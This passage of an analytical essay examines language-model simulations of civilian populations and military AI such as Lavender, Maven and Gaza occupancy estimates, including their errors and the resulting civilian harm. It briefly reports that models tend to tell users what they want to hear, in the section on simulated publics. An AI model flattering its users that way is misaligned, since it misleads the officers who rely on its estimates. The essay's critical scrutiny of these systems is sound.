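Outside North America and Western Europe, most tests cover places where ordinary polling works. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) compares simulated answers with a survey in Chile, and *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) does the same for South Korea. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* reviews earlier work, including a simulated survey of Egypt and the United States in Arabic and English, and reports that results varied from country to country.

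Afrobarometer's 39 countries include some with active insurgencies, such as Mali and Nigeria, but Bang and colleagues give one score for the whole continent. A much worse result for a district under attack could go unnoticed.

In *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, Gara (2026) had nine models place 80 political parties from the Middle East and North Africa on scales such as economic policy and the role of religion. The models agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. Gara has not yet compared the placements with human experts' judgments and does not treat agreement as accuracy. Bang and colleagues' finding that models share their errors supports this caution. The study also concerns parties, whose programs and records are public, so it would provide little evidence of what ordinary people, such as a shopkeeper in Mosul, think of them.

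No published study appears to compare a language-model population with Ukrainians under bombardment, people displaced within Sudan, or Afghans during the war. This may be partly because such a test is expensive. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) notes that researchers find simulation attractive for populations that are hard to reach, but that checking it requires human data that can cost as much as a survey. In a war zone, the difficulty of surveying people makes a simulation both more attractive and harder to test.

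### A simulated crowd in a school shooting

*Implicit Behavioral Alignment of Language Agents in High-Stakes Crowd Simulations* (Wang, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), funded by the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office, put 80 civilians simulated by a language model in a virtual school with a gunman. Each civilian could see and hear only what was nearby, and could talk to others, move, hide, stay still or fight. Another language model then sorted each civilian's actions into one of six types of behavior.

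The researchers compared the simulated crowd with estimates by experts in crisis response. The experts expected 28 percent of people to run with the crowd, 26 percent to hide where they were, 12 percent to run and then hide, 12 percent to run alone, 12 percent to freeze and 10 percent to fight. The simulated civilians almost always ran or hid. On average across four language models, 47 percent of the simulated civilians would have had to act differently to match the experts' estimates.

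To close the gap, a program rewrote the personalities of civilians whose behavior was too common and ran the simulation again, up to 15 times. One was Robert Chen, a 45-year-old math teacher who was at first analytical and patient, with a dry sense of humor. When too few civilians froze, the program made him anxious and easily overwhelmed, but he kept hiding. Later, when too few fought, it made him commanding and heroic, and he attacked the gunman.

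After the rewriting, only 16 percent of the civilians would have had to act differently. The researchers report an 84 percent reduction in the gap, averaged over four measures. The count of misplaced civilians fell by 65 percent, from 47 to 16. For two of the four language models, ordering each civilian to behave in a certain way matched the experts even better, but the researchers disliked this because civilians told to hide did so next to an open exit.

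This is a clever way to make a training exercise look right, but the match is not evidence that the simulation predicts behavior, because the program adjusted the crowd until it fit the experts' numbers. When the researchers moved the rewritten civilians to an office building, about a quarter of them would have had to act differently to match what experts expected, compared with half of an unadjusted crowd. This is better evidence because the program had not tuned them for that building. But the researchers acknowledge that experts' expectations may miss rare reactions. A correct total also doesn't show what an individual, such as a patient math teacher, would do.

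### Why errors may grow in war

Language models learn about people from text, and many civilians in war zones write very little. Gara points out that the language tools researchers use to study politics work poorly for Arabic, and far less text exists in Pashto than in Arabic. A farmer who can't read appears mostly in what other people have written about him. Even among Americans, Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) warns against replacing surveys with simulations for groups that are rare in a model's training data.

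Fear changes what people say, and therefore what a model can learn from them. *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* (2023) notes that respondents' fears distort polls in wartime Russia. Three independent polling projects there got similar results on the main questions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the same fear could have affected all three. Jennifer Clark of HTS had the same problem with her interviews in Iraq. A model could perfectly reproduce the answers people give when afraid and still be wrong about what they will do once the soldiers leave.

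War also changes opinions quickly. Bang and colleagues found that when American pollsters repeated a question, the previous result, typically 12 days old, was as informative as a new sample of 286 respondents, and far more informative than a model working without any survey data. The old result is useful because most opinions barely change in 12 days, but in a district that has just come under new control, it may be worthless. A model's training data can be much older than that. *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (2023) tested a GPT model's predictions of American opinion on the war in Ukraine. The model's training data ended before the 2022 invasion, so it could only extrapolate from what Americans had thought about other issues.

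Models can also interpret the same question differently. Gara's models differed most on parties that had just overthrown a government. Their answers agreed on the facts, but some models interpreted "the regime" as the old government and others as the new one.

Training models to be helpful and safe may also soften their answers. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more likely than the people they modeled to say that people are fair and trustworthy, but could not tell whether this came from the training text or from later training. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that models without this later training are better suited to simulations in which people speak in their own words. Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) studied agents playing cooperation games in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*. According to Wang and colleagues'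 summary, the agents cooperated too much.

The evidence from simulated crises is mixed. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with American university students in four crisis games, including one about Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. They mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation, but like the students, they chose harsher actions in the second round. The models' softness may therefore show more in their explanations than in their choices. They were also playing governments and organizations, and a model that plays a foreign ministry well may be poor at predicting whether a family will flee.

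The size of these errors matters even when an analyst combines a model with real interviews. Suppose a model is as accurate as a sample of 17 people before a war but only 3 people during it, which is slightly worse than guessing that every answer is equally popular. An analyst who has 26 good interviews and doesn't know about the drop still gives the model the weight of 17 people. By Bang and colleagues' formula, the average squared error will be 72 percent larger than with the interviews alone.

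### Volkova's local agents

Svitlana Volkova, chief of AI at the company Aptima, has worked since at least 2017 on simulating social behavior and measuring how well the simulations match reality, partly for DARPA programs. In Military.com's *Cognitive Warfare and the Modeling of Human Behavior*, she said language models alone "are not sufficient to model human behavior." She prefers systems that combine language models with memory, interaction and learning from rewards. To keep agents from defaulting to Western views, she aligns them with a real population using surveys, news, and posts from Telegram, X and the Russian social network VK.

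Aligning agents with social media posts is a sensible answer to sparse and outdated text, since a Telegram channel may discuss this morning's shelling. But the people who post are not a random sample of the population. *Opponents and proponents of the war in Ukraine in Russian social media* uses VK data and notes that many opposition users had left the network years before the full-scale invasion. Agents aligned with VK would therefore make Russians look more united behind the war than they are, and collecting more VK posts would not correct this.

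It is also unclear how much recent local information helps. Bang and colleagues showed Claude Fable 5.2 recent results from other American pollsters, and its worth rose only from 30 people to 31. When they showed it other answers from the same survey, its worth rose to 54. Social media posts may help more where a model has less information to start with, but nobody seems to have measured this.

Volkova herself called validation "totally understudied." She checks whether simulated people discuss the same topics as real ones, express similar feelings, change over time in similar ways, and pass information through similar networks. These checks are stricter than asking whether the output looks plausible, and a simulation that failed them would deserve little trust. But if the comparison data come from social media, a simulation can pass all of them by imitating the people who post. Researchers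 would have to ask people who don't post to find out whether the simulation represents them too.

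## AI models of civilians in military use

Armed forces already use, or want to buy, AI systems that estimate what a population thinks, how many civilians are in a place, and which people or objects to attack, although researchers have not settled how closely simulated people match real ones. The public evidence about these systems varies widely. NATO showed a simulated society to Latvian television, while most of what outsiders know about Israel's systems comes from anonymous officers.

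| System | What it estimates | Best public evidence | Known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNESIS 2026 society | Public reactions | Official announcement, press reports | None published |
| US special operations request | Public reactions | Procurement document | Nothing known to exist yet |
| Indo-Pacific digital twins | Public reactions | Developer's abstract | Resemblance to real posts |
| Gaza occupancy estimates | Civilians in a building | Unnamed officers, one official interview | None published |
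| Lavender | Who is a militant | Unnamed officers; the army disputes their account | About 90 percent in an internal check |
| Maven | Vehicles, people and buildings in images | Official statements, a book, press investigations | Under 30 percent in some conditions |

### Simulated publics

In October 2026, teams from 13 countries took part in SYNESIS 2026, a three-day exercise in Riga, Latvia. According to Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026), they practiced on a Latvian-built simulation of a society. The teams had to respond to a developing crisis while preventing panic, and the simulation measured how the public reacted. 24 Канал's *Украина одержала победу на учениях НАТО по стратегическим коммуникациям* (2026) adds that the modeling helped teams choose different approaches for different groups of people.

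Jānis Sārts directs the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which organized the exercise. He said teams could see in real time whether they were keeping the public's confidence or losing it to the other side. As an example of the threat, he cited a campaign to blame Ukraine instead of Russia that began four hours after 19 drones arrived in Poland.

The exercise took place, but nobody has published evidence that the simulated public behaves like a real one. NATO StratCom COE promised that AI agents would deepen "the insights into simulated audiences", but its announcement described no comparison with real Latvians or anyone else. As with the Army's JNEM simulation, the lack of evidence may not matter much for training.

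Ukraine's team won, but neither news report explains how the organizers chose the winner. If the simulated public decided the result, the win would be mildly encouraging, because a simulation in which people with years of real experience do well is probably realistic in some respects. Sārts also said that Ukrainian colleagues rated the exercise highly, which is useful evidence about the training but weaker evidence about the model.

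The same center's simulation platform, the InfoRange, also includes modeled audiences. NATO StratCom COE wants it to provide a "validation environment for concepts and doctrines" as well as training. Validation is riskier than training because officers may apply a doctrine to real people after testing it only on simulated ones.

The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) describes a list of technology that US Special Operations Command hopes to buy within five to seven years. For its propaganda work, the command wants to try out campaigns on "agent-based replicas of individuals and groups" and to test scenarios on "comprehensive models of entire societies." The Army wanted much the same from Project Camelot in 1964. The document is good evidence of what the command wants, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such a model or been contracted to build one.

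The command also wants software that can examine the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages, then write messages to influence those particular people. This goes beyond estimating a population's mood. A spokesman, Dan Lessard, replied that Pentagon rules require human oversight and that the operations do not target Americans. Neither point helps with accuracy, because the person overseeing a message still needs a way to tell whether the model of the foreign society is wrong.

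Emerson Brooking, a former Pentagon adviser now at the Atlantic Council, thought that officers dealing with a country they barely know might rely on an AI that tells them "what they already want to hear." This is a prediction, but language models do tend to agree with their users, and an officer who knows little about a country would have trouble noticing when one does.

The most detailed public description of such a system is *Culturally Aligned Validated Population Simulation for Credible Deterrence in the Information Environment* (2026), by Svitlana Volkova of Aptima. It describes digital twins trained on data from the Philippines, China and Taiwan to meet the needs of US Indo-Pacific Command. Planners choose a goal and an audience, the system writes messages, and the simulated population reacts. Other software then measures changes in opinion and emotion so planners can revise the messages.

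To make the twins sound local, Volkova's method maps a community's posts by meaning, so that similar posts lie close together. It treats the crowded parts of the map as a sign of what the community accepts. The model then trains on pairs of responses, learning to favor the one from a crowded part over the one from a sparse part. Volkova reports that this brought simulated posts about Russia and Ukraine closer to real ones.

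This could easily make the twins worse at representing opinions people keep to themselves. If Chinese users rarely criticize their government online because they fear punishment, criticism will lie in a sparse part of the map and the model will learn to avoid it. A planner testing a message meant for quiet doubters would find almost none in the simulation. The abstract reports the test on Russian and Ukrainian material but no results for the three populations the command cares about.

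### Counting the people in a house

An army that plans to bomb a building has to estimate how many civilians are inside. In October 2023, Israeli officers showed The New York Times a system that used mobile phone signals to estimate how many people had left each part of northern Gaza. A general told the newspaper that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave commanders the information they needed to make decisions. His interview is good evidence that the system existed, but most of what outsiders know about how the army used such estimates in strikes comes from unnamed officers.

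Six Israeli intelligence officers described the method to Yuval Abraham, whose investigation *'Lavender'* appeared in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Software began with the number of people who had lived in a house before the war. It then reduced that number by the share of residents who had supposedly left the neighborhood:

estimated occupants = prewar residents × share of the neighborhood still present

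If half the people in a neighborhood had left, the model counted a house with ten residents as a house with five. One officer said the model was "not connected to reality." He said that in earlier wars the army had watched a house to check the number, but that it now skipped this step to save time.

The method can fail even when the phone data are perfect. Suppose 20 houses had ten residents each, and half of the 200 people have left. Families usually leave together, so ten houses may be empty and ten still full. The software puts five people in every house, which gives the correct total of 100 but the wrong figure for each house.

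The errors also don't cancel out across the houses the army bombs, because an army that strikes a house when it believes a militant is at home will tend to pick houses whose families stayed. In this example, strikes on the ten full houses would endanger 100 people when the software predicted 50. The true number could be higher still if displaced relatives have moved in. A phone with a dead battery also looks much like one whose owner has left.

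In December 2024 The New York Times also reported that the army had relied on phone use across a wider neighborhood instead of watching the particular building. The two investigations agree on how the method worked. Neither could measure the method's average error, because that would require the army's estimate for each house and a count of the people actually there.

### Lavender's 10 percent

Lavender instead estimated whether a particular person belonged to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's sources said it used surveillance data to give almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. It was trained on the records of known militants, and could raise a person's score for things like changing phones often or sharing a messaging group with a militant.

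At one stage it had marked 37,000 people as potential targets, as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also recounts. Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of the marked people by hand, found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas, and approved broad use of the list. If the same rate held for everyone on it, the number of people wrongly marked was:

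37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

If the army checked 300 people at random, the true number could reasonably be anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

Lavender could mistake 3,700 civilians for militants and still be right about nearly all civilians. Gaza had more than two million residents who were not militants, so an engineer could truthfully report that the system cleared more than 99.8 percent of them. The same problem arises with rare riots, but here a false alarm can put an innocent person's home on a list for bombing.

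The average error rate also hides differences within the list. One officer told Abraham that the number of targets depended on where the army set the cutoff score. People just above the cutoff are the doubtful cases. If 97 percent of the 20,000 highest-scoring people were correctly identified, for example, that group would include 600 mistakes. The other 3,100 mistakes would be among the remaining 17,000 people, an error rate of 18 percent.

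The 10 percent error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. They reportedly looked for a link to Hamas, but Hamas governed Gaza and employed many people who did no fighting, so someone could have such a link and still be a civilian under the laws of war. The army often bombed correctly identified militants at home, and the error rate doesn't count harm to their families.

Human review was apparently minimal. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." At that speed, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

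The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The denial matters because no outsider has seen the software or the sample. But six officers described the system in detail, and the army's reply confirms that some system of this kind existed. The list's existence is therefore much better established than the 10 percent error rate, which rests on the officers' memory of an internal check. The army has not published how many of the 37,000 people on the list it attacked, so 3,700 is an estimate of people wrongly marked, not of people wrongly killed.

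### Maven is mostly a system for finding objects

The Pentagon's Project Maven, which writers often mention alongside Lavender, is chiefly a targeting and data system and does not model how civilians think or behave. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) explains its two main parts. Computer vision software, trained on huge amounts of drone video and other imagery, detects objects such as vehicles. Palantir's Maven Smart System then combines feeds from drones, radar, satellites and text on one screen so that officers can decide faster. The closest the project comes to modeling behavior is pattern-of-life analysis, which tracks the routines of people under surveillance.

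The official claims are mostly about speed. According to Airwars, the admiral who led the agency responsible for Maven put the system's capacity at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that a 20-person team using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If those 20 people had to review 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

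Maven's accuracy depends heavily on conditions. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an Intercept article, cites figures from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. The first Maven models detected objects with under 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times under 10 percent. Later versions are presumably more accurate.

A correct detection can still lead to a mistaken attack on civilians. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, writes that the three men inside were on their way home from work at an olive press. Two died, and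 the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander no information about who was in it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi works for Airwars, which records civilian harm in war. In November 2026 he published the first serious attempt to compare civilian deaths in a place before and after Maven arrived there. According to Manson, Maven arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at a base used by American special forces. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that month with those from the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

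| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or hurt | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had stayed as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

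The timing suggests that looser rules for strikes led to the increase, though Maven might have caused some of it, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. In 2017, before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." His administration dropped the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International counted 34 strikes in 2017 after that declaration and 47 in 2018, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate* (2019). The surge began in April, and strikes averaged about 3.8 a month from April to December 2017 and 3.9 a month in 2018. The pace therefore jumped eight months before Maven arrived and hardly changed in Maven's first year.

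The number of strikes and raids later rose again. Defense One (2019) cites a count by the think tank New America of 55 by October 2019, already more than in all of 2018. US Africa Command said that Somali forces had become more capable and more active, and that better Somali intelligence after raids had helped to develop more targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). The command had an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible, and a before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of these changes from that of Maven.

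The rise in harm per strike is the more interesting result, because a larger number of strikes can't explain it by itself, but it is also the less certain one. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from about 9 of 64 (one in 7) to about 31 of 153 (one in 5). If the risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Looser rules could also explain the rise.

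The totals are also sensitive to single events. On 6 December 2017, a drone strike in the village of Illimey reportedly killed five civilians, though the United States maintained that the dead belonged to al-Shabaab, the insurgent group it was fighting. The strike happened in the month that divides Shabibi's two periods. If he counted those five deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one would reduce the increase from 3.2-fold to 2.5-fold.

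The way people collected the records may also have changed. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on pre-2019 strikes. If researchers looked harder in the later years, they would have found more deaths even if the strikes had not changed.

Shabibi acknowledges most of the other possible causes, and he is right that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia. The people who promised more accurate targeting should have to provide that evidence. But the same numbers are weak evidence that Maven made strikes more dangerous. Maven could have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more. Palantir replied to Airwars and The Intercept that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war," but it offered no figures from Somalia or anywhere else.

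### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence about the site, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

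Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That may be true. If the file on the site was out of date, the software could have displayed it correctly and still have led officers to a school. But the lack of evidence is a weak defense while the records that could provide it remain secret. The defense also leaves out the effect of speed. Suppose one target file in 200 is badly out of date. A staff that approves ten targets a day will meet such a file about once in three weeks and may have time to notice, while one that approves 1,000 a day will meet five of them every day.

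A quick human check would not catch this kind of error if the reviewer looks at the same old file. Catching it requires new information, such as a recent image or a call to someone who knows the street. Brigades in Afghanistan had a slower version of this problem with outdated Human Terrain Team reports. At a hearing in September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

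Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the Minab strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

### What outsiders can learn without the records

Investigators can show that a strike killed a particular person, and sometimes how the mistake happened. One well-documented death is enough to disprove a claim that no civilians were killed, and Amnesty disproved such a claim by Africa Command about Somalia. Estimating whether AI makes these deaths more or less common requires far more cases and a record of which strikes used AI.

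If AI raised the share of strikes that harm civilians from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, researchers would need about 680 strikes with AI and 680 similar strikes without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports 106 strikes in Somalia this year as of 3 December, during a record-breaking campaign. At that rate, collecting enough cases there would take about 12 years. The war in Iran passed 1,000 targets in a day, but if Maven helped with all of them, researchers would have no strikes without it for comparison.

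The records are also getting worse. Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and it may not always know. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and the chief technology officer of US Central Command said Maven had helped identify targets. The military later acknowledged that it had killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student.

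When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson for the command first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process." The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology officer had described. If the command had no way of knowing, the lack of any indication is little evidence that AI was not used. The Pentagon's letter of condolence to al-Rawi's brother did not mention how al-Rawi had died.

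## Which lessons carry over to AI models of civilians

When the military uses a computer model of a village instead of sending a team, residents avoid the armed visit that made consent so doubtful under HTS. But they also lose the chance to refuse, ask a question or complain. The change therefore weakens some of the anthropologists' objections and strengthens others, especially those about how the military uses the data.

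### The case for the models

Three HTS social scientists died from attacks in the field. An analyst who questions a simulated village from an office does not face that danger, and no real villager risks punishment by insurgents for talking to Americans.

A staff can also test a plan on a model before anyone gets hurt. A Human Terrain Team had to go on patrol to learn how people might react to the closing of one outpost, but a staff with a model could compare ten versions of the plan overnight. The model would only have to beat the officer's own guess, because the brigade probably has no anthropologist who knows the area. Such guesses can be wrong, as when some Marines early in the Iraq war thought a black flag marked an enemy house.

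HTS never had enough people, and the Army now has no human terrain teams to send. A model could cover every district on the first day of a war.

The best argument for modeling civilians is that a model could warn an army about civilians it is about to harm. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon plan that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the plan's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the past year. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible that an officer who sees a crowded market on a map is less likely to shell it. An army can also make such a map without modeling what people think, the task at which population models have done worst.

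An army could design its system to overcount civilians rather than undercount them. Unlike the Israeli software in Gaza, the system could raise the prewar number of people in a house but lower it only if someone had watched the house. The army would then call off some strikes on empty buildings, which is a real military disadvantage, but the software could no longer make a full house look half empty.

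### Consent without a conversation

Nicholas Krohley of HTS interviewed Iraqis during house searches. They could hardly refuse, but they knew that someone working with the Americans was questioning them. People whose posts and phone records go into a model are not coerced by soldiers, but their information is used without anyone questioning them. Lavender reportedly scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. One interviewer working at Krohley's pace of 30 or 40 people a day would have needed about 180 years to speak to that many.

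American research rules give these people little protection. The Common Rule covers information about people only if it is identifiable and private, so a public post usually falls outside it. Since 2019 the rule's definition of research has also excluded "authorized operational activities" in support of defense and intelligence, so Army lawyers could argue that a program like HTS wasn't doing research.

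A university team that develops a population model with Pentagon money probably does count as doing research, but a review board may well exempt the project if it uses only public data. The Association of Internet Researchers sets a higher standard in its guidelines, though they are voluntary. The association asks researchers to consider what people expected when they posted and to take more care with vulnerable groups. A teenager in Mosul who complains online about a checkpoint probably expects his friends to read it, and he would be in much more danger than an American student if the wrong person read it.

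Opinion surveys raise a related problem. Someone who answers a pollster in Mali has agreed to take part in a survey, but may object if an army uses the answers to build a model of her district. If people come to expect this, they may stop talking to pollsters. This concern is a milder version of the American Anthropological Association's fear in 2007 that HTS would endanger anthropologists who had nothing to do with it. Nobody seems to have measured the damage in either case.

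AI can make the consent problem better or worse, depending on whether the model describes a group or an individual. Simulating a poll from anonymous totals does little wrong to any one person, and less than interviewing someone during a house search. Compiling a secret file on a named man from his calls and contacts is worse than anything HTS normally did.

### From understanding people to targeting them

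An officer could have used an HTS report to find someone, but he had to get hold of the report and read it first. Software makes finding people much easier. An analyst can use a set of posts to learn that a neighborhood is angry about the price of bread, then use the same posts seconds later to see who is angriest.

Leaving out names, as Krohley's team did in Baghdad, protects people less when the data come from their phones. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that knowing where a person was at four times was enough to single out 95 percent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone records.

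Data for protecting civilians can also serve other purposes. Congress requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps commands prevent and assess harm to civilians. According to the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, the center built a layer of civilian data for Maven, designed to support "targeting, fires, intelligence, civil affairs, and planning tasks." The center also sent a senior artillery targeting specialist to adapt the layer for uses other than protecting civilians.

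Showing this information to targeting officers makes sense, because a map of schools can't protect anyone if the people who choose targets can't see it. But it matters what else is in the layer, because officers could use a record of which families support the insurgents to add targets, whereas they should only ever use a record of a school to remove one. The department's public account doesn't list the data in the layer.

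So AI makes the control problem worse, and keeping the data entirely away from targeting would prevent one of its best uses. The military could instead let targeting officers use civilian data to cancel or delay an attack but not to propose one. A programmer could enforce part of this rule by showing those officers where people are and how many, but not their names. The rule would still depend on the honesty of whoever controlled access.

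### Errors that nobody outside can correct

The Afghan man who caught a British patrol walking through the wheat could shout at the soldiers, but he couldn't object to a model's predictions because he wouldn't know that the model existed, what it predicted about him or which neighbor he had been mistaken for.

This can be deadly even when the error is simple. *Faster, not wiser*, by the legal scholar Luke Moffett (2026), reports that a US inquiry traced the strike on the school in Minab to an old target file. The file still listed the school as part of a military compound, although the two had been separate for years. The girls' parents could have corrected the file if they had been able to see it.

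Armies have a fair reason to hide how a system scores people, since a militant who knew that changing phones raised his score would keep his phone. That reason doesn't apply to a list of buildings that an army believes are schools and clinics. Outsiders could check such a list without learning anything about how the army finds its enemies.

American law already requires the Pentagon to give the public a way to report civilian casualties, but that helps only after an attack. A similar channel for reporting that a building is a school would be cheap, although the military would have to check the reports because an enemy could report an arms depot as a school.

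### Fewer experts and fewer refusals

HTS struggled to find people who knew the region, even at very high salaries. A language model costs almost nothing to question and always produces an answer. If an officer asks it to play the leading sheikh of Tissa Nissan, it will probably do so, even though Krohley concluded that the district had no such man. Jennifer Clark of HTS put a heavy disclaimer on interviews she didn't trust, but a simulated poll has one only if somebody adds it.

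The military therefore still needs experts, who now have to judge answers instead of collecting them, and they remain hard to find. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that at least 14 parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring and training qualified people for civilian-harm work, which includes analyzing the civilian environment. Brigade staffs couldn't check the entries in the 2005 laptop database, and a fluent model may make such gaps harder to notice.

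AI also changes who can refuse. Some HTS members turned down requests for help with targeting, and any of them could quit. A company can train a model to decline such requests, but a customer may be able to retrain it or buy a different one. The people who build models can still refuse. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse, but other companies continued the project. Refusing is also harder for an engineer who never learns what the model is for, whereas an HTS member usually worked in the same headquarters as the officer making the request.

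### Measuring the time saved

The best-publicized result from the Pentagon's civilian-protection center is a gain in speed. The Department of War reports that the center built a prototype AI assistant to help staff analyze civilian data. In an Army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, the assistant cut the time civil affairs staff needed to validate that data by 97 percent. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions.

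The corps' requests are the same kind of evidence as the HTS commanders' praise. Officers liked a tool that saved them work, and they may have been right to, since a staff that checks faster can check more places. But the department gives no figure for errors. An evaluator could get one by planting 50 false entries among 1,000 real ones and counting how many the staff catch with and without the assistant. If they catch 40 alone and 25 with its help, the extra speed doesn't justify the additional errors they miss.

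AI could make evaluation much easier than it was for HTS. Software can log every question and prediction with its date, so evaluators could later compare the predictions with events. They would also need a record of those events, but the Pentagon has stopped funding the database meant to hold reports of civilian harm.

The lack of such a record is already a problem. The Intercept (2026) reports that in May the top American commander in the war with Iran said the military had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) finds that the military has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. If nobody established who had died in a building, it would be hard to detect that a model had wrongly predicted the building was empty.

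### Krohley wants researchers back at the front

Krohley himself now wants academics to deploy with front-line units again. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) notes that systems such as Maven run mostly on data about enemy forces. He argues that they can be used to find the members of an armed network, but not to explain why the network grows back within months. He thinks American forces made the same mistake in the last two decades of war by treating insurgent networks as if they had no roots in the surrounding society.

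His second point is that military planners depend on social media and online news to understand civilians, and AI agents can now fill both with invented people. One such system can run thousands of accounts, each with its own posting history. A model trained on this material may describe a population that doesn't exist.

Krohley wants the military to use its own AI to filter out the fakes, but he doubts this will be enough. Soldiers should also write analysis in a consistent form instead of just collecting facts. Academics should work beside them and produce reports that go directly into the military's AI systems.

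He is right that local information matters. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, one real survey result made a language model far more accurate about groups within the surveyed population. He also assumes that commanders will act on better information, but his own team's warnings about Tissa Nissan changed nothing. A warning that every headquarters can see might be harder to ignore than two papers from one team, but he gives no example of this.

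The form of the reports is another difficulty. Software works best with uniform entries, but Krohley complains about the "reductive, fill-in-the-blank templates" that the military used to give people. MAP-HT, the HTS database, had the same problem, and few teams used it.

The obvious objection to Krohley's proposal is that it would recreate HTS. Academics accompanied by armed soldiers would question residents, and his essay doesn't mention consent. The data would also be harder to control than in 2007, because he wants the reports to go directly into the systems the military uses to develop targets.

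*Mapping the Human Terrain* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by former intelligence soldier Tyler Fleming, shows how easily these jobs merge. Fleming asks the Army to train many more soldiers to gather information from local people. The same soldiers would gauge a population's feelings and help identify "high-value individuals," and he likes the idea of "a dragnet across an entire population." He is at least open about this being intelligence work. Residents who knew what the soldiers did would have good reason to keep quiet about their neighbors.

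Krohley could answer that much of the information a model lacks isn't about named people. A researcher can find out who maintains the canals, when the market is busy or why flour has become expensive without recording anyone's opinion of the Taliban. The HTS member who got soldiers to stop interfering with irrigation needed roughly this kind of knowledge. If the academics collected only such facts, residents would be in much less danger, though still in some. Krohley's team never asked for names, so he may well accept such a limit, but he would need to write it into the plan.

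### Who can still say no

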